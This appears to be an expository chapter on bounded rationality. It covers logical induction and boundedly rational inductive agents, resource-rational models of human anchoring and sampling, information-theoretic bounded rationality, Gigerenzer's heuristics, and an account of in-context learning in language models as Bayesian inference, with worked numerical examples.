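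The usual betting argument for probability leads to the same conclusion. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and a rational agent is supposed to never accept one. Suppose $\phi$ is false and the agent pays 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true. The ticket is worthless in every possible case, so anyone who had already calculated the digit could use it to make a Dutch book against the agent. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly strong, since the bookmaker only needs to know one mathematical fact that the agent doesn't.

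Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an agent should have to satisfy $P(A) \le P(B)$ only once it has proved that $A$ implies $B$. Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that the rules of probability should apply only to a limited set of sentences and to the inferences the agent can carry out among them. Relaxing the rules in this way allows the agent to assign $\phi$ a probability of 0.1, but also 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues address what the probability should be before anyone has a proof.

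### Prices on mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. On each day $n$, a program publishes a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence $\phi$ in a formal language. A share in $\phi$ is worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover adds to a list $D_n$ of proved sentences. For example, $D_n$ might hold every sentence with a proof of at most $n$ characters from the standard axioms for whole numbers. The aim is for each sentence to have a sensible price long before the prover reaches it.

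The program must trade with every trader at its own prices. A trader is another program, which takes the day and the price history as input and outputs orders. If $\phi$ costs 40 cents and $\psi$ costs 30, a trader that buys three shares of $\phi$ and sells two of $\psi$ pays 60 cents. A trader is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to compute its orders for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

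Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover confirms the sentence on the tenth day, the trader has never had more than 5 dollars at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day for ever. This trader exploits the market. In general, call a way of assigning true or false to every sentence a world, and let $W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n)$ be what the trader's cash and shares would be worth in world $W$ after its first $n$ orders. The trader exploits the market if the set

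$$\{\, W(T_1 + \cdots + T_n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ logically possible given } D_n \,\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. Its losses stay within some fixed sum, while its gains can grow without end.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once the prover lists "$\phi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every remaining world, even if nobody ever learns which of the two sentences is true.

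A *logical inductor* is a computable market that no efficiently computable trader exploits. This requirement is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. The agent violates it only if some quick method makes money from the agent again and again. Selling the agent one worthless ticket doesn't count, even if the seller spent a century calculating the digit.

### Why a program can set such prices

The construction is possible because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. If the trader's orders change continuously, there must be a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

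Suppose only two traders are interested in $\phi$. At a price of $p$ dollars, one buys $100(0.12 - p)$ shares and the other buys $50(0.06 - p)$, where a negative number means a sale. At 10 cents, the first trader buys two shares and the other sells two. The orders cancel, so the market neither gains nor loses, whatever the digit is. If traders wanted to buy at every price below a dollar, the market could charge a dollar, and the buyers would make no profit.

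Orders for one sentence may depend on the prices of others, so the program has to find all the prices together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the traders' combined order buys only sentences priced at a dollar and sells only those priced at zero. The program approximates these prices closely by brute force, trying lists of prices until it finds one at which the combined order would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in any world. This limit keeps the total gain over all days below one dollar. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there would be about 10<sup>40</sup> lists to try.

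There are infinitely many traders, but on day $n$ the program considers only the first $n$ on a list that eventually includes every efficiently computable one. It also gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more. Without budgets, one trader's endless losses could hide another's endless gains in the combined account. The program runs every trader $k$ with every budget of $b$ dollars and weights its orders by $2^{-k-b}$. The most that all of them together can lose is

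$$\sum_{k \ge 1} \sum_{b \ge 1} b\, 2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

The prices keep the combined gain below one dollar, so no trader on the list exploits the market. If one did, its unlimited gains would outweigh the 2 dollars, and the combined account would also grow without limit.

The same sums give little protection against any one trader. The combined account gains less than 1 dollar and the other traders lose at most 2 dollars, so trader $k$ with budget $b$ can win anything below $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. For the hundredth trader, with a budget of one dollar, that limit is about 8 × 10<sup>30</sup> dollars.

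### How the price of a 7 approaches ten cents

Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at $n = 4$ already has far too many digits to write down. Let $\phi_n$ be the sentence "the digit at the $n$th of these positions is a 7". The sentence is easy to write, but the prover will not prove or disprove it until long after day $n$.

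Suppose the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ fell below 9 cents on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share on each of those days. If one in ten of the sentences is true, a thousand shares cost at most 90 dollars and pay about 100. Because the trader must limit its unsettled bets, it may have to wait a very long time between purchases. But the definition of exploitation sets no time limit, and the trader's profit would grow without bound. Another trader could profit in the same way by selling if the price rose above 11 cents on infinitely many days. The price of the newest sentence must therefore eventually stay between 9 and 11 cents, and the same argument works for any narrower range around 10. Each older sentence's price later moves to 0 or 1 dollar as the prover calculates its digit.

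The argument needs the digits to look random to the traders. Let a selection rule give each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with weights that add up to infinity. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,[\phi_i \text{ is true}]}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} = p$$

for every rule that a trader could compute from the day and the price history, where the bracket is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. Under this condition, the theorem says that $P_n(\phi_n)$ approaches $p$. If some quick rule picked out positions where a 7 was twice as common, traders would use it and the prices at those positions would rise to 20 cents. The condition remains an assumption about π.

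The prices also become consistent with logical relations between sentences. The ten prices for "this digit is 0", "this digit is 1" and so on approach a total of one dollar, even while the digit is still unknown. Similarly, if a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, the price on day $n$ of "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" approaches a dollar as $n$ grows. This happens even if there is no general proof about the program's output and running it on that input would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

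Correct prices can still have a bad record. Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and the parity of one distant digit of pi determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. The right price for each new sentence is 50 cents. If a cluster of a billion turns out to be true, the market will have priced a billion true sentences in a row at 50 cents. Nobody could have profited from this without predicting the digit, so it isn't a predictable error.

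Logical induction is therefore a clear example of the "no predictable error" reading of "as if", with the efficiently computable traders as the observers. Unlike KataGo, a logical inductor has all of these adversaries on its list from the start, but traders far down the list join late and with tiny weights.

### Agents that test their advisers

A logical inductor sets prices but doesn't make decisions. An agent could use the prices to calculate expected utilities, but this fails when a payoff depends on the agent's own choice. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with two options. The first pays 0.5 for certain, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew all of mathematics would know what its program would choose. If the program would choose the first option, the second would pay 1, and if it would choose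 the second, that option would pay 0, so in either case the agent should switch. No agent can therefore both know its choice in this problem and choose the better option.

Their alternative is the *boundedly rational inductive agent*, which never has to judge what reward it would have received from an option it did not take. In each round $t$ of a long series of decisions, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as $e_t$ and then receives the actual reward $r_t$, with both values between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward $h_t$ for taking it. Oesterheld and colleagues place two conditions on the agent.

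The agent must not overestimate its rewards, on average, in the long run:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (e_t - r_t) \le 0$$

It must also have grounds for ignoring a hypothesis. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where $h_t > e_t$, meaning that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects. Let $M$ be the set of rounds that count as tests of the hypothesis, in all of which the agent must have taken the recommended option. The hypothesis's record after $T$ rounds is

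$$L_T = \sum_{t \in M,\ t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

The agent *covers* the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely many times, or if $L_T$ falls towards minus infinity over the rounds $T$ in which it rejects the hypothesis. An agent that covers a hypothesis whose promises are met therefore can't keep rejecting it forever.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates and one that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Meeting both restricts what the agent can choose. Suppose it can take a sure 0.15 or a bet that pays 1 if a distant decimal digit of π is a 7, with a new digit in each round. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.15. Its record is always exactly 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times and must eventually estimate at least 0.15 in every round. Since the agent can't overestimate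 forever, it must also earn at least 0.15 on average in the long run. If it can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.1 on average, and taking the bet in a fraction $f$ of rounds earns an average of $0.15 - 0.05f$, so $f$ must shrink to zero.

If the sure payment were only 0.05, hypotheses that recommend the bet and promise a reward just under 0.1 would keep their promises, so the agent would have to take the bet in nearly every round.

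### Ten rounds by hand

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues describe one that holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance in each round. The allowance shrinks over time, but its total grows without limit, so even a hypothesis with a very poor record is eventually tested again.

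Suppose there are two hypotheses. The safe one recommends the sure payment and promises 0.15. The bold one recommends betting on a 7 and promises 0.5. Each starts with wealth of 0.20 and receives an allowance of $0.12/t$ after round $t$. None of the digits the agent bets on is a 7.

| Round | Bold bid | Safe bid | Agent's choice | Reward | Bold hypothesis's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
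| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 | Bet on 7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Sure payment | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | Bet on 7 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 to 9 | 0.04 rising to 0.146 | 0.15 | Sure payment | 0.15 each time | 0.159 |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.15 | Bet on 7 | 0 | 0.012 |

If the bets keep losing, the bold hypothesis can next afford to win in rounds 34 and 118. By then it has been tested five times, and its record is −2.5. The agent's estimates have exceeded its rewards by about 0.84 in total, or 0.007 a round. A 7 in round 34 would have raised the bold hypothesis's wealth to 1, enough for two more bets at 0.5 each, which together return only 0.2 on average.

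The auction takes little compute compared with the bounded versions of AIXI. If each hypothesis may take time proportional to $g(t)$ in round $t$, the agent can run in time $g(t)\,q(t)$, where $q$ grows without limit but as slowly as the designer likes. The agent needs the extra factor $q(t)$, because otherwise some hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and could never test it.

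However, a slowly growing $q$ means that the agent considers few hypotheses at a time, and those late in the list get very little money. In an example allowance from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis $i$ receives $1/(t\,i^2)$ in round $t$. Starting with no money, the tenth hypothesis needs about 1.8 million rounds to save the 0.15 it takes to match the safe hypothesis, and the twentieth needs about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Even if the twentieth could calculate the digits perfectly, the agent would not benefit from it until then.

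A designer can choose a larger allowance, such as $1/(\sqrt{t}\,i^2)$, which cuts the twentieth hypothesis's wait to about 940 rounds. This also permits more overestimation, because the agent's total overestimation can be as large as the total allowance. After 10,000 rounds, the average overestimate is at most 0.0016 with the smaller allowance and 0.033 with the larger one. These limits hold at a definite time, but they don't limit how long the agent takes to find good advice. If the list contains programs in order of length, a 20-bit program comes at about the millionth place, and would wait about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds even with the larger allowance.

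### Games between two such agents

Oesterheld and colleagues also have two of these agents play the same game against each other every round, each trying to maximise only its reward for that round. In the long run, each earns on average at least its *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move. This guarantee can be weak. In matching pennies, each player chooses a side of a coin, and one player wins 1 if the sides match while the other wins 1 if they don't. Any fixed move can lose every time, so the maximin payoff is 0, although a player who tosses the coin can expect ½.

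A second theorem is that, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are two agents that meet the conditions and play as close to that pattern as one likes. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Each player's maximin payoff is the 0.25 guaranteed by defecting, so lasting cooperation, which gives both 0.75, is possible. Standard learning methods that aim to minimise regret always end up defecting in this game.

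The proof shows how cooperation can persist. Both agents cooperate in most rounds and always estimate, say, 0.5. In occasional test rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than 0.5 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns only 0.25, so each test lowers its record by 0.75. The agent may keep rejecting it, even though defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 1.

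These tests are valid under the definition, but they don't represent normal play. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with the two conditions, not that it is likely. It also allows a pattern in which one player defects against a cooperating partner every second round, which leaves the partner with an average of 0.375. Predicting how two such agents would play requires knowing how each schedules its tests.

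### Guarantees that bind at no particular time

A theorem in *Logical Induction* counts against the theory as a guide to action. If we change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A program could also price every new claim that a digit of pi is a 7 at 99 cents for a billion years, and it would still meet the criterion if it behaved well afterwards. The conditions on boundedly rational inductive agents also ignore any finite number of rounds. MacFie points out that no asymptotic standard depends on a finite set of cases.

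Garrabrant and colleagues say that prices become accurate "in a timely manner" if, for every margin $\varepsilon$, there is a day $N$ after which the price of the $n$th sentence on day $n$ stays within $\varepsilon$ of the right value. The definition puts no limit on $N$, whereas Solomonoff's theorem at least limits the total error.

A defender can reply that nobody would build the perverse program, and that computer scientists routinely judge methods by how they perform on ever larger inputs. That standard usually works because the constants it ignores are modest, as with the van's route. In Levin search the constants are astronomical, and the weights in the logical inductor and the waiting times in the auction look much more like those constants than like the van's. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

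Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, admit that their logical inductor wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about. They say practical systems will rely on shortcuts, but expect engineers to build more reliable systems if they can relate those shortcuts to an algorithm that is known to behave well in principle. The theory does cover learning by thinking, which Solomonoff induction leaves out. But to judge a particular system by it, an engineer would need to know how far that system's prices may be from the ideal today, and the logical induction criterion gives no such figure.

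Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a designer can write down a boundedly rational inductive agent without the search that bounded optimality requires, but that the agent behaves well only in the limit. For loading a single van by nine o'clock, the Held-Karp method would be more useful than either theory.

### Odds on a single conjecture

Many of the questions that matter to mathematicians come up only once. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can give the right odds on it. MacFie gives a reason. A program that simply prints "true" and one that prints "false" are both extremely fast, and one of them answers the question perfectly. Any standard that scores programs by their results on this question alone must rank that program above one that carefully answers "90 per cent". Odds such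 as 90 per cent can score better than the alternatives only across a set of questions that no quick program answers perfectly.

The choice of that set can determine the odds. MacFie discusses an example from the logician Kurt Gödel, who considered the claim that for every $n$, at least one digit other than 0 appears between the $n$th and $n^2$th digits of π. Gödel said that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as we check larger $n$. The logician George Boolos asked for which $n$ the probability would exceed 0.999.

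If we treat the digits as random, the probability exceeds 0.999 once we have checked $n = 2$, where only the third digit matters and it isn't 0. For $n = 3$, five digits would all have to be 0, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and larger values of $n$ add almost nothing to that chance. But this calculation assumes that the digits of π behave like random ones forever. If we doubt that, we need odds on another single mathematical claim, and we can't work out those odds by checking more digits.

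Logical induction doesn't follow Gödel's suggestion either. If a general claim is true but has no proof from the axioms, its price settles below a dollar, however many individual cases the prover confirms. Gaifman had proposed in 1964 that belief in a general claim should instead approach certainty as the confirmed cases come to include all of them. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can meet this requirement and also have probabilities that are coherent in the limit. They kept computability and coherence and gave up Gaifman's requirement.

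## People who anchor on a first guess, and how to count the cost of thinking

The inductive agents described above may need millions of rounds to find good advice, but people often have to give an estimate within seconds. Psychologists can predict some of the errors in these estimates. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participants then estimated the percentage, and those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. This effect of a first number on a later estimate is called anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the first number, called the anchor, and adjust it, but usually stop too soon.

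An ideal Bayesian would ignore the wheel. But if each adjustment takes time or effort, stopping early may be the best policy, and anchoring could be a sign that people use limited resources well. Testing this idea requires a way to measure that time or effort.

### Adjusting a guess one step at a time

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, proposed that people estimate by a kind of random sampling and stop before the influence of the starting point has worn off. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, gives a fuller version, in which a person starts from the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to the estimate. They always accept the change if their knowledge makes the new value more plausible than the current one, and they accept it half the time if the new value is only half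 as plausible. After enough steps, the estimate is a random draw from the person's beliefs, whatever the anchor was.

Each step reduces the average bias by roughly a constant factor $r$. If $a$ is the anchor and $x$ is the value that the person's knowledge supports, the average estimate after $t$ steps is about

$$a\,r^t + (1 - r^t)\,x$$

The best number of steps minimises the expected cost of the error plus the cost of the steps, where each step costs $\gamma$:

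$$t^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_t \left\{ E[\text{error cost after } t \text{ steps}] + \gamma t \right\}$$

Suppose someone estimates the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by adjusting down from 100°C, the boiling point at sea level, and their knowledge of air pressure supports an answer of 70°C. Each step of adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 70°C. The person loses one point for each degree of error and one point for each step. Ignoring random scatter, another step is worth taking while the estimate is more than 5 degrees above 70°C, so the person takes nine steps and answers 74°C. If each step loses three points instead, the person takes only four and answers 82°C.

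The model assumes that people set the number of steps in advance, at the value that works best on average, rather than weighing up each step as they go. This avoids the regress of deliberating about how long to deliberate. Under the best policy in this model, anyone who knows the anchor can guess whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

However, a person who knew that four steps cover 59 per cent of the distance could correct the answer with one calculation. The estimate has moved 17.7 degrees, so the full distance is 17.7 / 0.59 = 30 degrees, which gives 70°C. The corrected answer would vary more from one attempt to the next but would have no average bias. The model excludes this shortcut because it only allows people to propose a change and accept or reject it. Stopping early is therefore best only among programs built from those operations, just as the best mail sorter was best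 only among those built from the available procedures.

### Resource-rational analysis

The model is an example of resource-rational analysis, which applies bounded optimality to the human mind. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) presents it as a general way to understand human cognition as the best use of limited computational resources.

The researcher first defines the problem that people are solving, such as estimating a number with as little error as possible. The researcher then assumes a set of basic mental operations and how much time or effort each one takes. Next, the researcher derives the best procedure these operations allow and compares its answers and response times with people's. If they don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the operations and tries again.

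This method makes more specific predictions than the claim that people use shortcuts. For example, it predicts how much further people will adjust if the penalty for errors increases. But the last step also lets a researcher keep changing the assumptions until some version of the theory fits.

### Predicting when a bus will leave

In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) tested the anchoring model by setting some of the costs of time and error. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departures and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would depart. They started each prediction with 100 points, worth one cent. Depending on the condition, they lost 30 points a second, 10 points for each unit of error, both or neither. With both penalties, a prediction that took 1.5 seconds and missed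 by 2 units scored 35 points.

Each participant made 20 predictions in each of the four conditions. The first experiment had 24 participants after Lieder and colleagues excluded people who had misunderstood the task. These participants received no anchor, so the researchers estimated one from the pattern of the participants' errors. In the second experiment, 43 participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after a stated time. The table shows how far the average prediction moved from the estimated anchor towards the actual departure time.

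| Penalty | No anchor given | Anchor given |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly, as the model predicts. But the percentages don't show how close people came to the best possible predictions. The actual departure times were partly random, so an ideal predictor's answers would have varied less than the departures did, and this method would have scored even that predictor below 100 per cent.

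Participants also cared about more than points. When they lost points only for taking time, the best way to score was to click anywhere immediately, but they still adjusted by about a fifth or a quarter of the distance. They presumably wanted to be right even when accuracy earned no points, and the experimenters didn't measure how much participants valued this.

After the first experiment, Lieder and colleagues could not be sure whether people had started from an anchor or their answers "merely look as if they did so." The second experiment only partly resolves this. A late anchor raised the average prediction from 10.0 to 12.1 minutes after the first bus was due. On the route the paper describes, buses run 20 minutes apart, so the early and late anchors would be too. If people had started from those times and adjusted by less than a third, their predictions should have differed by about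 14 minutes instead of 2. The stated time influenced people's answers, but most of them probably didn't start from it.

### When one sample is enough

The anchoring model needs many steps to produce one good sample from a person's beliefs. Other researchers have studied how many samples a decision needs. When people estimate the total baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes, their median answer is close to an ideal Bayesian's. But individual answers are spread out much like the ideal Bayesian's probabilities, as if each person had imagined one cake, or a few, and reported the result. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei point out that the apparently optimal predictions are averages over many people, and propose that each individual uses a simple rule and a small sample.

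Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, reply that deciding from very few samples can be the best policy. In their simplest case, an agent chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The better option is correct with probability $p$, which the agent doesn't know. The agent imagines $k$ possible outcomes, each drawn from its beliefs, and picks the option that wins in most of them. If $q$ is the probability that this is the better option, the agent is right with probability

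$$qp + (1 - q)(1 - p)$$

If $p$ is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1, a random guess is right 50 per cent of the time. One sample raises this to 66.7 per cent and three samples to 70 per cent, while unlimited samples reach only 75 per cent. The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement.

Suppose that a sample takes 1 second, acting on a decision takes 5, and the agent gains 1 for each correct choice and loses 1 for each mistake. In an hour, an agent that uses one sample makes 600 decisions, gets 400 right and gains 200. An agent that uses three samples makes 450 decisions, gets 315 right and gains 180. If acting takes 20 seconds, the agent does better with three samples, gaining about 63 in an hour rather than 57. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They also considered agents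 that stop as soon as the samples favour one option clearly enough, and found that these need about as many samples as agents that take a fixed number.

If mistakes carry no penalty, an agent can do best by not thinking at all. Suppose sampling and acting each take one second. In 100 seconds, an agent that guesses at random makes 100 decisions and gets about 50 right. An agent that takes one sample before each decision makes only 50 decisions, so it would have to get every one right to match the random guesser.

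These calculations assume that all decisions have equal stakes and that time saved on one can go to another. Deciding from one sample works badly when a rare outcome is disastrous. Suppose a bet wins 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01, for an average loss of 1.01. An agent that imagines only one outcome before deciding will accept this bet 99 per cent of the time. People who learn about risks from experience do tend to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

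The calculations also assume that the agent can draw samples from its exact beliefs. Approximate inference is hard in general, so even one such sample may take a lot of computation. Lieder's model instead uses a rough sample that still depends on the anchor.

### A price for departing from habit

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, avoid specifying the mental steps. Their agent has a default policy, $p_0$, which gives the probability of each action before any deliberation. It then chooses new probabilities $p$ that maximise expected utility minus a price for departing from the default:

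$$\sum_a p(a)\,U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$$

The second sum is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as $p$ moves away from it. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so $U(a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p(a)}{p_0(a)}$ must be the same for every action. This gives

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b p_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

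When $\beta$ is close to 0, deliberation is heavily penalised and the agent follows its default. As $\beta$ grows, the agent approaches an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which is why Ortega and colleagues call $\beta$ the degree of rationality.

Suppose a driver takes the ring road out of habit on 80 per cent of days and the bridge on the other 20 per cent. Taking the bridge has a utility of 1 and taking the ring road has a utility of 0.

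| $\beta$ | Chance of taking the bridge | Price of deliberation | Utility after the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.29 | 0.68 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, always taking the bridge would carry a deliberation penalty of 3.2 for a utility gain of 1, so the driver mostly follows habit. Even with $\beta = 5$, always taking the bridge is worth slightly less than taking it 97 per cent of the time.

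An agent can produce these choices without calculating the formulas. It draws options at random from the default policy and accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility. The driver could accept the bridge whenever it comes to mind and the ring road with probability $e^{-\beta}$. This takes about 1.5 attempts on average when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 4.9 when it is 5. Like Simon's house seller, the driver stops at the first option that is good enough, but the standard for good enough is partly random here.

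### Whether the theory can fail

Suppose we observe the driver taking the bridge on 60 per cent of days. With the same default, this is optimal if $e^\beta = 6$, so $\beta$ is about 1.8. Any other frequency between 20 and 100 per cent would fit some positive value of $\beta$, and a different default could explain a lower frequency. If a researcher can choose the cost of thinking after seeing the behaviour, saying that the driver acts as if making the best use of limited resources tells us almost nothing. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that, for any policy, someone can construct a quantity that the policy maximises.

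The usual reply is that researchers must fix the cost of thinking independently and then use it to predict new behaviour. If the advantage of the bridge doubles to 2 and $\beta$ stays the same, the driver should take it on 90 per cent of days. If the driver takes it on only 65 per cent, the theory has failed unless $\beta$ has changed too. It might have, for example if the driver was tired, but that claim needs separate evidence.

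Published studies meet this standard only in part. In each of the earlier anchoring experiments that Lieder simulated, the model's beliefs came from a separate survey, but Lieder usually chose the step size and the cost per step to fit the results. In one experiment, people adjusted less while memorising eight letters. The model reproduced this with a cost per step of 4.58 per cent of the error cost under the memory load and 0.003 per cent without it. Memorising eight letters seems unlikely to raise the cost of a mental step about 1,500-fold.

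In another experiment, the fitted number of steps rose from 5 to 1,000 when people were paid for accuracy. With these numbers, the model predicted that payment would reduce anchoring by 42 per cent, but the observed reduction was 8 per cent. A fitted cost that varies this much may be compensating for another flaw in the model.

Earlier experimenters had found that payment increased adjustment when people came up with their own anchor but not when the experimenter supplied one. In one of the stricter tests of the model, Lieder fitted it to the results for people's own anchors, which gave 5 steps of adjustment without payment and 9 with it. Lieder then used those numbers, and a step size from a different experiment, to predict the results for supplied anchors. The model correctly predicted that payment would have no effect, with an adjustment of about 44 per cent either way. Extra steps made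 no difference because people knew less about the quantities in the questions with supplied anchors, so nearby values seemed about equally plausible and the steps went in both directions. For people's own anchors, though, the model gave an increase of 13 percentage points with payment, when the observed increase was 33.

Lieder also reused both parameters from one experiment to predict how people would date the defeat of Attila the Hun after seeing various anchors. The model correctly predicted that estimates would rise steadily with the anchor, but it overestimated the effect of the highest one. Estimates varied so much that the test wasn't very precise.

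The bus experiments are better in one respect, because the experimenters set the penalties in advance. But the main prediction covered only the direction of the change, and many theories predict that people will try harder when accuracy is rewarded. With two levels of each penalty, the experiments also couldn't show whether people adjust their effort gradually or switch between a fast and a slow way of thinking, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge. Vul and colleagues don't fit a cost, but they consider a range of possible sampling times without measuring how long a person's samples take. These studies give good evidence that people respond to the costs of time and error, but much weaker evidence that they adjust by the best amount.

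### Gigerenzer and simple heuristics

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects the search for an optimum under constraints. In his view, people have a collection of simple rules, or heuristics, and a rule is rational if it fits the environment where they use it. He also thinks the best trade-off between accuracy and effort is often too hard to work out.

One of these rules, called take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative clue and considers the next clue only if the first doesn't distinguish them. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. The first has an airport, while the second has a university and a major football team. Take-the-best chooses the first city if an airport is the most informative clue. If the best possible weights for an airport, a university and a team are 4, 2 and 1, the rule is right to ignore the other clues, because they add up to only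 3. With these weights, it always agrees with the full calculation and takes much less work. But if the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the second city scores 4 and the first only 3, so the rule chooses wrongly.

A simple rule can do better than a more complicated one when people have seen few examples, because they may estimate the extra weights badly. The advantage is only over other limited methods, since an ideal Bayesian would allow for that uncertainty.

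Gigerenzer's approach and resource-rational analysis differ less than they seem to. The best program for a limited mind may well be a simple heuristic, and evolution or learning could have found it without the person calculating a trade-off. The two approaches differ more over whether researchers should derive such rules from assumed costs or discover them by studying people and their environments. Gigerenzer's approach doesn't need to put a number on the cost of thinking, but it faces a similar objection, because a researcher with enough heuristics to choose from can find one that fits almost any behaviour. The theory therefore also has to predict in advance which heuristic people will use.

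## Language models tested against Bayesian and expected-utility standards

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its designers don't build in Bayes' rule or a utility function, so any resemblance to an ideal Bayesian or an expected-utility maximiser has to come from training. Researchers can test for this resemblance more thoroughly in models than in people, because they can ask a model the same question hundreds of times without the earlier answers affecting the later ones.

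### Learning from examples in a prompt

If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". With different examples, the right continuation might be "a physicist". The network's weights don't change while it reads the prompt, so it has to learn the task from the examples alone, which researchers call in-context learning.

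Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model is in effect applying Bayes' rule. In their theory, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines how likely each word is to follow another. A good predictor has to infer the concept from the text so far. Its prediction is then an average over concepts:

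$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concepts}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Prompts contain unnatural joins between examples, since real biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these joins may fit a wrong concept better than the right one. Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the most probable answer is still the best one if each example provides more evidence for the right concept than a join can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept by 8 to 1 and each join favours a wrong one by at most 3 to 1. Five examples then favour the right concept by at least about 135 to 1. If a join could favour the wrong concept by 10 to 1, the theorem's guarantee would no longer hold.

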